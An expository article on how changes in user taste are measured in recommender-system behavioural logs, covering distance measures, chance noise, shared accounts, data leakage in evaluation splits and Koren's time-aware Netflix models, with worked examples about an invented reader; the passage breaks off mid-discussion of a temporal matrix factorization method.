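# How user tastes change over time in recommender-system and behavioural logs

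## What behavioural logs record and how a change of taste is measured

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will probably want next from a catalogue too large to browse. Film services, music players, online shops and news sites use them. Most of these systems learn about people from a behavioural log, which is a time-stamped record of what users did on the service, such as clicks, plays, purchases and ratings. Because the log keeps everything, its older entries may describe tastes a user no longer has. The obvious ways to measure how fast tastes change tend to overstate the speed.

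Nadia, an invented user, has an account with an online magazine that covers science, cookery, sport and much else. She clicks on about ten articles a month and occasionally rates one from one to five stars.

### What a log contains

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) defines an interaction as any recorded event that links a user to an item. Each log entry records the user, the item, and attributes such as the type of action and the time. Nadia's click on an article, for example, might be recorded as "Nadia, article 4182, click, 3 March, 21:14".

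Some entries are explicit feedback, in which the user deliberately expresses an opinion through a rating, a like or a review. The rest are implicit feedback, such as clicks, views and purchases, from which the service has to infer an opinion. Implicit feedback is plentiful because users produce it without extra effort, but it is weak evidence. Nadia may click on a headline and then dislike the article. A missing entry is even weaker evidence. If she never clicked on a sport article, she may dislike sport, or the site may never have shown her one. A later section covers how far the recommender shapes its own log.

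The same star rating from the same user can mean different things at different times. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, describes a user who once gave three stars to express indifference and now gives them to express dissatisfaction. He adds that people rate items relative to whatever else they rated in the same short period.

### From the log to a prediction

Collaborative filtering predicts what one user will like from the recorded behaviour of many users. It does not need data about what the articles contain. If readers who clicked on the same articles as Nadia also tended to click on a piece about fermentation, the system recommends that piece to her.

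One common way of doing this is the latent factor model, which gives each user and each item a list of learned numbers and predicts liking from how well the two lists match. For films, Koren suggests, one of the numbers might track comedy against drama and another the amount of action, while others have no meaning that a person could name. The version he starts from predicts the rating r that user u will give to item i as

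r = μ + b_u + b_i + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is how far this user tends to rate above or below that average, and b_i is how far the item's ratings tend to fall above or below it. The last term measures the match between user and item by multiplying each number in the item's list q_i by the corresponding number in the user's list p_u and adding up the products. Training looks for values that make the squared errors on known ratings small, with a penalty on large values so that the model does not memorise a user who has left only a few ratings.

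Suppose the average rating on Nadia's magazine is 3.6. She is a slightly harsh judge (b_u = −0.3), and the fermentation article is popular (b_i = +0.4). Her list is (0.8, −0.5) and the article's is (0.5, 0.2), so the match is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 and the predicted rating is 4.0 stars. A year later, she gives articles like this one 3.7. She may have lost interest in the subject, with her first number falling from 0.8 to 0.2. Or she may have become harsher in general, with b_u falling from −0.3 to −0.6, while her interests stayed the same. Either change lowers the prediction by 0.3 stars, so we can't tell from a single rating which one happened. We also need her ratings of other kinds of article, because greater harshness would lower all of them.

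### Drift, and what exactly has aged

In machine learning, concept drift is a change over time in the relation that a model has learned between its inputs and what it predicts. Drift is sudden when Nadia, who reads articles about astronomy, has a baby and switches within a week to articles about infant sleep. It is gradual when she moves from popular science to history over two or three years, and recurring when she returns to recipes every December.

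Koren argues that much of this drift in recommender systems is specific to individual users. Each customer drifts at a different time and in a different direction, and leaves only a little data from which to detect the change. Classic work on concept drift looks instead for one change that affects the whole population, such as a new product or a holiday season. From here on, "taste drift" means only the part of concept drift that comes from a change in what a particular user likes.

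*Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2026) attributes drift to a mixture of user behaviour, changes in the system such as a new interface, and outside events. How long a recommender can go without maintenance also depends on which of three parts has gone stale.

- The stored picture of the user: Nadia's recent clicks, or the list of numbers that stands for her.
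- The model's parameters: everything learned in training about how articles relate to one another and how a history turns into a prediction.
- The catalogue: the articles on offer, which the magazine adds to every day.

In the latent factor model above, Nadia's numbers are parameters, so the model's representation of her goes out of date along with its other parameters. Other designs separate the two. A sequential recommender, for example, predicts the next item from a user's history, taken as an ordered list. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time to Split* that such a system in production often runs for a day or a week before its next training, but can use everything the user has done in the meantime. It can use Nadia's click from ten minutes ago even if its parameters date from last Sunday. A frozen model (one that stays in use without further parameter updates) can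 therefore still have an up-to-date representation of its users.

An experiment by Lavoura and colleagues shows that a change in the catalogue can look like a change in taste. They took five-star book reviews by 1,488 users of Goodreads, a book review site, and split them into 2013 and 2014. They then gave new identifiers to a random half of the books in the 2014 data, so that any algorithm would treat them as new books. They trained one model on the earlier period only and another on both years, and compared how often each placed a user's held-out 2014 book among its top 20 recommendations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on both years scored 0.18 higher with a neighbourhood method and about 0.28 higher with two methods that learn lists of numbers. The relabelling changed no reader's taste, so it would be badly wrong to attribute the whole gap to taste drift. Some of the gap presumably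 reflects real differences between the two years, but the experiment was not designed to measure how much.

### The distance between two interest profiles

One can also leave the models aside and look directly at what people did. An interest profile is the list of shares of a user's activity that go to each topic, genre or category in a period. If Nadia made n(a) clicks in month a, and n_k(a) of them went to topic k, her share for that topic is

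s_k(a) = n_k(a) / n(a)

To compare month a with month b, take the difference in share for every topic, ignore its sign, and add the differences up. The result is the L1 distance, and half of it is the total variation distance:

L1(a, b) = Σ_k |s_k(a) − s_k(b)|

TV(a, b) = ½ · L1(a, b)

Suppose Nadia clicked on six science articles and four cookery articles in March, then on four science articles and six cookery articles in April. Her profiles are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The L1 distance between them is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the total variation distance is half that, 0.2. The total variation distance is the fraction of her activity that would have to move to another topic to turn one profile into the other, here two clicks out of ten. It runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with no topic in common, while L1 runs from 0 to 2. Comparing published figures therefore requires knowing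 which distance the researchers used.

The measured change also depends on how finely topics are divided. If "science" is a single topic, a reader who drops astronomy for medicine has a distance of zero. If it is split into thirty subfields, she will appear to change all the time, mostly because the categories are so narrow.

### How much distance chance alone produces

Suppose Nadia likes science and cookery equally and this never changes. Each of her ten clicks a month is then like the toss of a fair coin. Her split between the two topics will usually differ from one month to the next, so the measured distance will seldom be zero even though her taste has stayed the same.

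Let X be the number of science clicks in March and Y the number in April. Both follow the binomial distribution for ten tosses. Cookery gets whatever science does not, so the two topics differ by the same amount and the L1 distance equals 2|X − Y|/10. Because the coin is fair, 10 − Y has the same distribution as Y, and X − Y therefore behaves like the number of heads in twenty tosses, minus ten. The average absolute gap between the heads in twenty tosses and the expected ten is

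10 × C(20, 10) / 2^20 = 10 × 184,756 / 1,048,576 ≈ 1.76

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten tosses out of twenty. The expected L1 distance is 2 × 1.76 / 10, or about 0.35, and the expected total variation distance about 0.18. This is for a reader whose taste is perfectly constant. The distance of 0.4 between her March and April profiles, which looked like a real move towards cookery, is nothing unusual: chance alone produces a distance at least that large in half of all pairs of months.

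The table gives the expected L1 distance between two months for readers who like all their topics equally and never change. This distance increases with the number of topics and decreases slowly with more clicks, in inverse proportion to the square root of their number.

| Clicks per month | Two topics | Five topics |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
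| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

For most real readers, the chance distance is probably larger than the one in the table, because the calculation treats every click as an independent choice. Someone absorbed in a story might read four articles on it in one evening, and those four clicks carry less information than four separate decisions would.

For a light user, a raw distance between two months is therefore almost meaningless by itself, because even a large real change barely stands out. If Nadia's true preference for science rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the true L1 distance is 0.4. With ten clicks a month, the expected measured distance is 0.48, compared with 0.35 if her preference had not changed at all.

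To separate drift from chance, an analyst can measure how distance grows with elapsed time, averaging over many users the distance between months that are one month apart, then two months apart, and so on up to a year or more. As long as the number of clicks stays similar, chance adds roughly the same amount at every gap. A flat curve therefore shows no sign of drift, however high it lies. A rising curve shows that something is changing, and its slope gives an idea of the speed. A curve that rises and then dips at twelve months suggests seasonal interests. The distances reported for Google News readers, discussed in the section on news reading, need to be interpreted in this way. As a check, the analyst can split one month's clicks at random into two halves and measure the distance between them, since taste has had no time to change between the halves. This distance must be compared with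 distances between other samples of the same small size.

The method needs users who stay, and many logs have few of them. In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined ten years of data from each of four popular sources, which were the film-rating site MovieLens, the review site Yelp and two product categories on Amazon. In all four, the average user was active for less than four years. On MovieLens the average was under one year, and many users entered all their ratings within a single day. Gusak and colleagues found something similar in an older MovieLens collection of a million ratings, where the median gap between one rating and the next is zero seconds. Users were evidently working through a list of films they had already seen. The timestamps record when users entered their opinions, so the data, though popular,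 is a poor basis for claims about how quickly taste in films changes.

A rising curve alone does not prove taste drift. If the magazine publishes more cookery every month, every reader's profile shifts, even if their preferences have not changed.

### How many observations a stable profile needs

In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Query Logs for Assessing Personalization Opportunities* (2006), Steve Wedig and Omid Madani of Yahoo Research asked how many queries it takes before a person's interests settle into a stable pattern that differs clearly from that of the population as a whole. According to a summary in the blog post *Potential of web search personalization* (2006), they analysed six months of Yahoo searches, with about 1.35 million cookies, 26 million searches and 20 million clicks, and found that it takes "a few hundred queries".

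Half of all queries came from users who made at least 100 in the six months. Users who reached a few hundred made up less than 3 per cent of all users and accounted for less than 25 per cent of queries. The average was about 19 queries per cookie over the six months.

Someone who makes fifty queries a month needs about half a year to accumulate a meaningful profile, and by then the early queries may describe interests that have already faded. Profiles built from shorter periods follow change more closely but are noisier. Wedig and Madani distinguished the long-term profile from "adjustment", in which the search engine reacts to what the person did a few minutes ago. Adjustment doesn't need a long history, and they thought even a single click could improve the results for the rest of a session.

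Their figures come from web search in 2006, where queries could be about anything. A listener's profile would stabilise much sooner on a music service with a dozen genres and forty plays a day per listener. They also counted users by cookie, which identifies a browser rather than a person, so someone with one computer at work and another at home appears as two users, each with only part of that person's history.

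### Several people behind one account

The opposite error, treating several people as one user, makes tastes appear to change when they have not. Koren notes that a service often cannot separate the members of a household who share an account, though their tastes differ and each should have a separate model. The log records a composite of them, which he calls a "meta-user".

A shared account can appear to change taste when only the split of clicks between its users has changed. Suppose Nadia's clicks are always 70 per cent science, 10 per cent sport and 20 per cent cookery, and those of her partner Tom, who uses the same account, are always 10 per cent science, 70 per cent sport and 20 per cent cookery. The total variation distance between their profiles is 0.6. In March Nadia makes 80 per cent of the clicks, so the account's profile is (0.58, 0.22, 0.20). In June she makes 40 per cent of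 them, and the profile is (0.34, 0.46, 0.20). The distance between the two months is 0.24, although neither person's tastes have changed. It equals the change in Nadia's share of the clicks (0.4) multiplied by the distance between the two people's profiles (0.6).

The chance distance described earlier shrinks as clicks accumulate, but the distance caused by account sharing stays at 0.24 even with a million clicks. Measuring how the distance grows over time helps only partly. If Tom and Nadia alternate irregularly, sharing raises the whole curve without changing its slope. But if a child takes over more of the account every year, the curve climbs steadily in a way that looks just like gradual taste drift.

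Koren suggests assuming that actions close together in time come from the same person. A model that allows a customer's taste to vary from day to day can then account for some of the switching between people. This helps with prediction but less with measuring changes in taste, because the model will fit the switch from Nadia to Tom as a change in one person, and nothing in the log can show that it was two people.

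### Testing in the order in which things happened

Comparing profiles shows whether behaviour changed. To measure how much the change reduces a recommender's accuracy, researchers train a model on one part of a log and test how well it predicts the rest. The result depends a good deal on how they divide the log.

A random split assigns interactions to training or testing at random, so a user's clicks from June may help to predict their click from March. In a time-ordered test, all the training data comes from before all the test data, as it would in real use. Leave-one-out usually holds back each user's last interaction and trains on all the others. Each user's test interaction then comes after their own training data, but the training data can still include other users' interactions from after that test interaction.

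Collaborative filtering can let later clicks influence predictions of earlier ones. Suppose Nadia cancelled her account in 2020. Ben, who had read many of the same articles, stayed until 2023. Chloe joined in 2021 and shares a good part of Ben's later reading. A model trained on everything except each person's last click places Nadia near Ben and Ben near Chloe, so it also places Nadia near Chloe, even though all of Chloe's clicks came after Nadia left. The model's prediction of Nadia's last click in 2020 therefore draws on data from as late as 2023. This is called data leakage, which means that the training data contain information that was not available at the time of the prediction. Ji and colleagues explain the mechanism with a similar three-user example, and *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) makes the same argument, adding that a single cut-off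 date for all users removes the problem.

Ji and colleagues tested four recommendation models on users whose last interaction fell in the fifth year of a ten-year log. They first trained the models on data only up to that year, then added one later year at a time. Once later years were added, all four models began to recommend items that did not yet exist at the time of the test. On Yelp, with all the later years included, the neural model NeuMF filled 5,205 of its 61,860 recommendation slots with such items, about 8 per cent. On MovieLens, the same model never recommended more than 27 such items.

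Compared with training that stopped at the test year, adding later data changed accuracy scores by between −38.1 and +89.5 per cent, depending on the model, the dataset and how much future data was included. On MovieLens the range was narrower, from −9.3 to +17.2 per cent. Leaked data can lower a score because a recommendation for an item that did not exist yet can never be a hit. The largest gains were on Amazon's music products, where the training set grew from 18,283 interactions to 114,004 as later years were added. A model with six times as much data may do better for that reason alone, so the figure of 89.5 per cent probably overstates the value of knowing the future. A score obtained with leakage cannot be corrected afterwards, because nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

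Leaky tests are nonetheless the norm. Mancino and colleagues reviewed 517 papers published between 2001 and 2024, which gave 1,497 pairings of a paper with a dataset. Random splits made up 35.8 per cent of the pairings, random leave-one-out 21.2 per cent, leave-one-out in time order 14.5 per cent, and other time-ordered splits 12.3 per cent. That last figure includes splits made separately within each user's history, which can also leak. Time-ordered methods have become more common since about 2016, though Mancino and colleagues caution that this may reflect the growth of sequential recommendation more than a change across the field. Even in sequential recommendation, a common cut-off date is rare. Gusak and colleagues checked 75 recent papers on sequential recommenders and found that 77.3 per cent used leave-one-out. *SplitLight* (2026), which presents a toolkit for inspecting datasets,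 reports that with leave-one-out on Diginetica, an online shopping log, 89 per cent of the test items show leakage.

The choice of test affects how models rank. Gusak and colleagues trained three sequential recommenders in more than 300 configurations on eight datasets. Their standard for a realistic test was one that sets a common cut-off date and has the model predict each later interaction in turn from everything before it. They measured how closely other tests reproduced this test's ranking of the configurations, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Leave-one-out reached 0.71. Tests that kept the cut-off date but scored only one later interaction per user reached 0.83 when they used the last interaction and 0.91 when they used a random one.

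The difference is smaller among the models anyone would use. When the same researchers compared only the best configuration of each model, leave-one-out gave an ordering close to the realistic one. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar result. Its main finding, that a simple heuristic competes with elaborate learned models, held up under a common cut-off date, where the heuristic came first on five of six datasets. A leaky test is therefore often good enough for deciding which method is better, but it is useless for measuring how fast a model goes out of date, because the model has already been trained on data from the period in which the ageing would show.

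Using the same cut-off date for all users also has drawbacks. When Gusak and colleagues held back the latest tenth of the interactions in each dataset, only 10 to 44 per cent of users remained in the test. The test period lasted 8 days for a music service and 1,100 days for the larger of two MovieLens datasets. An average over three years combines results from when the model was a week old with results from when it was badly out of date.

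The gap between a random and a time-ordered score reflects leakage, new items and whatever else happened after the cut-off, as well as drift, and it can vary a lot from one date to the next. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares the two kinds of test for three models that predict clicks on advertisements. It uses AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one. At one starting date, the models' AUC was 0.0135 to 0.0141 higher on the random split than on the time-ordered one. At a second starting date in the same log, the difference was between −0.0009 and +0.0008. A test at only one date could therefore have shown either a clear loss from one day to the next or none, depending on the date chosen. Gusak and colleagues mention a proposal by Scheidt and Beel to test models on a sequence of consecutive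 periods, which takes more computing time but shows how much the result depends on the date.

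## Film ratings: separating changing taste from changing rating habits

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, released more than 100 million subscriber ratings and offered a prize to anyone who could predict a further set of ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. Yehuda Koren, a member of the team that won in 2009, built a model in which almost every part of a rating can change with time. He found that much of the change in the log was in how people used the star scale. It is harder to establish how much their taste in films changed.

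### The data and the error measure

The ratings run from 31 December 1999 to 31 December 2005. According to Koren, about 480,000 subscribers rated 17,770 films. The average subscriber rated 208 films on 40 different days, or about five films per rating day. These ratings are a much better basis for studying change than the MovieLens logs described earlier.

According to Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Netflix took the last nine films each user had rated, or fewer for users with short histories, and split these ratings at random into three sets. Contestants received one set with its ratings and had to predict the other two. The test ratings therefore come from the end of each user's history, but the split does not follow time order or use a common cut-off date. As a result, the training data include other ratings from the same final stretch, sometimes from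 the same day, as well as later ratings by other people.

The contest measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If a model misses one rating by half a star and another by one and a half, its RMSE is √((0.25 + 2.25)/2), or about 1.12 stars. This is higher than the average miss of 1 star because squaring gives larger errors more weight.

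The scores lie close together, so even a difference in the third decimal place mattered. A lecture by Althoff (2019) lists an RMSE of 1.1296 for predicting the overall average for every rating, 1.0533 for predicting each film's own average, and 0.9514 for Netflix's system, Cinematch. The winning team reached 0.8554 after almost three years of work, by blending hundreds of models.

### What can change in the model

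Koren starts from the latent factor model of the previous section, r = μ + b_u + b_i + q_i · p_u. He lets three parts change over time: the film's general level b_i, the user's general level b_u, and the list of numbers p_u for the user's taste. He keeps the film's list q_i fixed because he regards films, unlike people, as static.

A film can become more popular when, for example, one of its actors appears in a new film. Koren expects such changes to take weeks or months, so he divides the six years into 30 bins of about ten weeks and gives every film a correction for each bin:

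b_i(t) = b_i + b_i,Bin(t)

Users can change from one day to the next, but few have enough ratings to fill thirty bins. For them he adds a slow trend and a separate term for each day on which the user rated anything:

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_u,t

The trend depends on how far day t lies from the user's average rating date, m_u:

dev_u(t) = sign(t − m_u) · |t − m_u|^0.4

The sign is negative before the average date and positive after it. Koren chose the exponent 0.4 because it gave the best predictions, and it makes the trend flatten out further from the average date. Ratings made 32, 243 and 1,024 days after that date have deviations of 4, 9 and 16. The number α_u determines whether the user becomes more generous or harsher, and how fast.

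The model includes a single-day term, b_u,t, because the ratings a user gives on one day tend to cluster around one value. Koren suggests that the user may be in a good or bad mood, the ratings may influence one another, or someone else in the household may be giving the ratings.

Each number in the user's taste list moves in the same two ways, with a trend and a single-day term of its own. For the k-th number,

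p_uk(t) = p_uk + α_uk · dev_u(t) + p_uk,t

One more ingredient has nothing to do with time. Which films people choose to rate reveals something about them, whatever number of stars they give. A model called SVD++ uses this by giving each film j a second list of numbers, y_j, and adding up these lists over all the films a user has rated. Koren's time-dependent version is timeSVD++, and its prediction rule is

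r_ui(t) = μ + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i · ( p_u(t) + (1/√n_u) · Σ_j y_j )

where n_u is the number of films the user has rated and the sum runs over those films. The division keeps the sum from growing out of hand for people who rate a lot.

### One rating by hand

Suppose Nadia, the invented magazine reader, also rents films and has rated 100 of them. She is about to rate a thriller, 243 days after her average rating date. The overall average rating is 3.6 stars. The taste list has only two numbers, to keep the arithmetic short. All the values below are made up.

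| Part of the model | Fixed part | Slow change | That day only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film's general level | 0.30 | −0.10 | none | 0.20 |
| Nadia's general level | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| Nadia's first taste number | 0.60 | −0.18 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Nadia's second taste number | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.10 |

For Nadia, each slow change is a trend number multiplied by the deviation of 9, so −0.18 comes from a trend of −0.02. The second lists of her 100 films add up to (2.0, −1.0). Divided by √100, that gives (0.2, −0.1), and adding it to her taste list of (0.5, −0.1) gives (0.7, −0.2). If the thriller's list is (0.5, −0.4), the match is 0.35 + 0.08 = 0.43, and the predicted rating is

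3.6 + 0.20 − 0.50 + 0.43 = 3.73

Without the changes over time, the prediction would have been 4.22 stars, a difference of 0.49. The film's loss of popularity accounts for 0.10 of that difference, Nadia's harsher rating for 0.30, and the change in her taste for only 0.09. These values are invented, and with others, taste could have accounted for most of the difference. With real data, the model has to estimate all three effects from the same star ratings.

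The model also has to estimate far more values than a typical user has ratings. An average user has supplied 208 ratings, but with 200 taste numbers and 40 rating days, the single-day taste terms alone come to 8,000 values. The penalty on large values keeps most of these close to zero. Koren sometimes left out the single-day terms to save memory.

### Where the accuracy came from

Koren first tested the general levels alone, without matching users to films. This baseline shows how much of the variation in ratings comes from general levels that change over time. It cannot make personal recommendations, because it ranks the films in the same or nearly the same order for everyone on a given day.

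| Baseline | RMSE | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No change over time | 0.9799 | |
| Film levels change every ten weeks or so | 0.9771 | 0.0028 |
| User levels also follow a slow trend | 0.9731 | 0.0040 |
| User levels also have a single-day term | 0.9605 | 0.0126 |
| Users' rating scales also change | 0.9555 | 0.0050 |

The last row adds a multiplier on the film's level, because a user who spreads ratings widely puts a good film further above the average than one who gives nearly everything three or four stars. The multiplier has a stable part and a part that varies by day. With it, a baseline that ignored personal taste came close to the 0.9514 scored by Netflix's own recommender.

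Single-day terms brought about half of the total improvement. They also accounted for most of the apparent benefit of a more flexible trend, whose bends had mostly been following days when a user rated unusually high or low. When Koren replaced the simple trend with a curve that could bend several times, the error fell from 0.9731 to 0.9714. Once the single-day terms were in the model, the same replacement reduced the error by only 0.0002.

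Some test ratings come from days on which the same user also has a rating in the training data, so part of the single-day gain comes from knowing how generous that user was that day. A service predicting next week's rating can't use this information. Koren sets the single-day terms to zero for new dates, which in Nadia's case would move the prediction for the following day from 3.73 to about 3.81. He argues that the terms still help because they account for unusual moods on particular days, which would otherwise distort the estimates of her lasting preferences. He compares this to cleaning the data. He does not report how much of the gain comes from each effect.

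The errors are lower with matching included. At 200 taste numbers, the error was 0.9009 for plain matrix factorization (the latent factor model from the previous section), 0.8911 for SVD++ and 0.8799 for timeSVD++. Allowing for change over time reduced the error by 0.0112, or about 1.3 per cent, which is more than the improvement from plain matrix factorization to SVD++. With only 20 taste numbers, timeSVD++ had an error of 0.8891, still lower than that of SVD++ with 200.

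The 0.0112 gain of timeSVD++ over SVD++ doesn't isolate the effect of changing taste, because timeSVD++ has moving general levels as well as moving taste lists. The moving levels had already improved the simple baseline by 0.0194 before the changing scale was added. They could account for all of the 0.0112 or only part of it, because the gains from different terms overlap. Separating the two effects would require a version with moving levels and fixed taste lists, and Koren reports none. In the prize report, he does give scores for 200 taste numbers, 0.8825 with the single-day taste terms and 0.8814 without them. That comparison is of little use, because he deliberately trained the version with those terms for twice as long to make it more useful in the blend.

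A similar improvement appears in data where taste had little time to change. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) reports that adding a time variable to a well-tuned factor model lowered the error on ten million MovieLens ratings from 0.7633 to 0.7587, about 0.6 per cent. Many MovieLens users enter all their ratings in a single day, so a good part of that improvement presumably comes from something other than changes in individual taste.

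When people rate films rarely, it is hard to tell changing taste from broad taste. *Dynamic Poisson Factorization* (2015) presents a model in which both users' interests and items' characteristics change over time. The model predicted better than static alternatives on Netflix data, but the paper notes that a few changing interests can produce the same sparse record as many fixed ones. If Nadia rates a western in January, a musical in May and a documentary in October, her taste may have moved from one genre to the next, or she may have liked all three all along. Koren's results hint at the same problem. The advantage of timeSVD++ over SVD++ shrank from 0.0160 with 10 taste numbers to 0.0112 with 200, possibly because a longer fixed list can represent as broad taste some of what a short list has to represent as change.

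Koren was certain that users' tastes change over the years, but he found that giving old ratings less weight made predictions worse, because much of the old preference persists and old ratings help to relate films to one another. In a second model, which predicts from a user's ratings of similar films, he let the influence of one rating on another fade with the time between them, at a speed learned separately for each user. This change, together with letting general rating levels vary over time, reduced the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885. The fading speeds are probably the closest the Netflix work comes to measuring directly how quickly people change, but Koren does not summarise their values, and a shared account would also produce a high speed.

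### How many films a person rates in a day

Pragmatic Theory, one of three groups that merged to form the winning team, noticed that the number of ratings a user gives on a day helps to predict what those ratings will be. Koren added this to his baseline by giving every film a separate correction for days when the user gave 1 to 6 ratings, 7 to 45, 46 to 308, and more. The error dropped from 0.9555 to 0.9278. Automatic tuning accounts for up to 0.0016 of that drop, but the rest is still larger than the combined gain from all the changes over time in the table above.

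Koren suspects that the cause is memory. People who rate dozens of films in one evening saw most of them long ago, and they rate the ones that come to mind. Suppose half the audience of a film would give it five stars and the other half two. If everyone rates it the next morning, it averages 3.5. If they rate it years later, when all its admirers still remember it but only one in five of the others does, the average is (5 + 0.2 × 2)/1.2 = 4.5 stars, even though nobody's opinion of the film has changed. For a notoriously bad film, the bias lowers the average, because those who hated it are the ones who remember it.

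Two observations support this explanation. First, the daily count helped much more when Koren attached it to films than when he attached it to users, as one would expect if particular films are memorable for being good or bad. Second, most of the benefit vanished in models that match users to films, since these already predict which users are likely to admire a film. In the model based on similar films, the count reduced the error by just 0.0015. Koren still calls the explanation a hypothesis, and adds that a company such as Netflix might have other data to add to the daily count, such as how long ago a user watched the film.

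The baseline already contained a single-day term for each user when Koren added the count, so the count must capture something that this term misses. The single-day term moves the predicted ratings of all the films Nadia rates on a given evening in the same direction, whereas the count raises some and lowers others. The two probably overlap, because a person who rates only remembered favourites that evening will also look unusually generous. The size of the overlap is unknown, since Koren does not give the error for a baseline with the count but without the single-day terms. Neither term is evidence of taste drift, because the single-day term describes a user's generosity on a particular day and the count, if Koren is right, describes which films people bother to rate.

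### The jump of early 2004

In early 2004 the average Netflix rating rose abruptly from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. This increase could make subscribers seem to enjoy films more in 2005 than in 2003. Koren considered three explanations for the increase.

The first explanation was that Netflix had become better at matching people with films, through improvements to its recommender or its website. Its suggestions led to 60 per cent of rentals, so better suggestions would soon show up in the ratings. The second was that people had started to use the scale differently, perhaps because Netflix had changed the labels next to the stars. This was Koren's conjecture, and he had no record of such a change, but five stars would have become easier to give if the label had gone from "superb movie" to "loved it". The third was that most users in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later,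 and these newcomers might be less demanding than the early adopters.

He rejected the third explanation because ratings also rose among customers who had been rating since before 2003. To compare the other two, he fitted timeSVD++ with 50 taste factors and split each prediction into general rating levels and the match between user and film. A change in how people used the scale should raise the first part, and better matching should raise the second.

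The match between users and films improved steadily from early 2004 onwards, while general rating levels made a single smaller jump at that time and then stayed there. Koren concluded that Netflix was getting better at finding films that suited people, and that something else had shifted the rating scale all at once, though he couldn't determine what.

The evidence for a one-time change in the scale is fairly good, because the early customers also show the shift and an abrupt change in everyone's taste is hard to believe. The steady improvement in matching is more open to question. Koren checked the early customers' overall ratings but does not separate the one-time shift from the steady improvement for them. Because so many customers joined after 2004, some of the improvement could come from a change in who was rating.

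Koren used the same split to study why films tend to receive higher ratings as they age, with age measured from a film's first rating in the data. The match between user and film rose almost in a straight line with age, while the general levels rose only between days 1,000 and 1,500. He suspected that the rise in general levels was a by-product of the 2004 jump, because films with a long history in the data get all their later ratings after it. When he kept only films at least 1,500 days old, which left about 44 million ratings, the match still rose but the general levels did not. People apparently watch a new film because it is new but pick an old one because they expect to like it, so the upward slope probably reflects more careful selection rather than a growing fondness for old films.

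*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), a survey of the contest, lists several things that change in such a log besides individual and collective taste: the films on offer, the person using the account, the day of the week, the season and the recommender itself. Koren had looked for weekly and seasonal patterns and found none that helped much with prediction.

### Taste that changes with experience

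In Koren's model, each user drifts in their own direction. McAuley and Leskovec proposed in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (2013) that part of the change follows a common course, because people learn to appreciate a kind of product as they consume more of it. In their account, how experienced a user is matters much more than the calendar date.

McAuley and Leskovec's model divides each user's history into stages and learns from the ratings where the divisions fall, so one person may pass through a stage in months and another in years. Users at the same stage can then inform predictions about each other even if they wrote their reviews many years apart. If Nadia discovers silent films in 2001 and Tom discovers them in 2005, a model that follows the calendar compares their ratings from 2005, when she has seen two hundred of these films and he has seen five. McAuley and Leskovec's model can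 compare his first year with hers.

They compared this model with three simpler schemes. In two, the whole community moved through the stages together, at fixed or learned dates. In the third, each user moved individually but at a uniform pace. On more than 15 million reviews from five product-rating sites, the model with individual, learned stages predicted ratings significantly better than standard recommenders and better than similar models in which the community or the products evolved.

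This is evidence that some changes in ratings are shared across users and happen in roughly the same order, which chance variation from month to month would not produce. It is less clear whether users' taste is developing. Experienced reviewers may also learn how other enthusiasts use the scale, and start giving a mediocre product a lower rating even though they enjoy it as much as before. People who stay long enough to become experts may also have differed from other users from the start.

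### Predicting forwards in time

Koren did not try to forecast how a user's preferences would change, which he thought would be very useful but too difficult with so little data on each person. His slow trend does continue past the last known rating, but he used it to separate lasting preferences from passing ones in past ratings.

Wu, Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Recurrent Recommender Networks* (2017) that the Netflix contest did not require forecasting. The test ratings came mostly from the final period, but the training data also covered that period, so contestants could use later ratings to estimate missing ones. This is the kind of data leakage described in the previous section.

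Their model gives each user and each film a fixed list of numbers and a current state. When a user rates some films, a neural network computes a new state from the old state, the new ratings and the date. A second network does the same for films. Both are recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. The predicted rating is the match between the two current states plus the match between the two fixed lists. The model learns one update rule for all users, whereas Koren's method learns a separate trend for each user.

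Wu and colleagues' model allows films to change in more than their overall popularity, a possibility Koren had ruled out. They mention *Plan 9 from Outer Space*. People once regarded it simply as a terrible film, but a cult following later enjoyed it because it was so bad. An Oscar can also change how people see a film.

Wu and colleagues tested their recurrent model only on ratings made after those it was trained on. In one experiment, they trained on Netflix ratings from June to November 2005 and predicted those from December. The model had a lower error than timeSVD++ and three other methods, with all five errors between 0.94 and 0.985. These errors are much higher than the 0.88 timeSVD++ achieved in the Netflix contest, but the shorter training period supplied only about a seventh of the ratings, so the gap does not measure how hard forecasting is. The recurrent model's advantage over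 timeSVD++ does not show how far users' tastes moved either, because the model also tracks the effects of films, seasons and prizes. Wu and colleagues considered it reasonable to ignore time in the Netflix contest because they thought opinions about films mostly change slowly.

A simpler forecasting method comes closer to isolating changes in users. In *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences*, Lo, Liao and colleagues kept the items fixed and let only the users' lists of numbers change. They divided each log into ten periods, estimated each user's list at several points in the first nine, and fitted a linear rule for how it changed from one point to the next. They used this rule to project the list into the tenth period and compared the resulting predictions with those of a static model.

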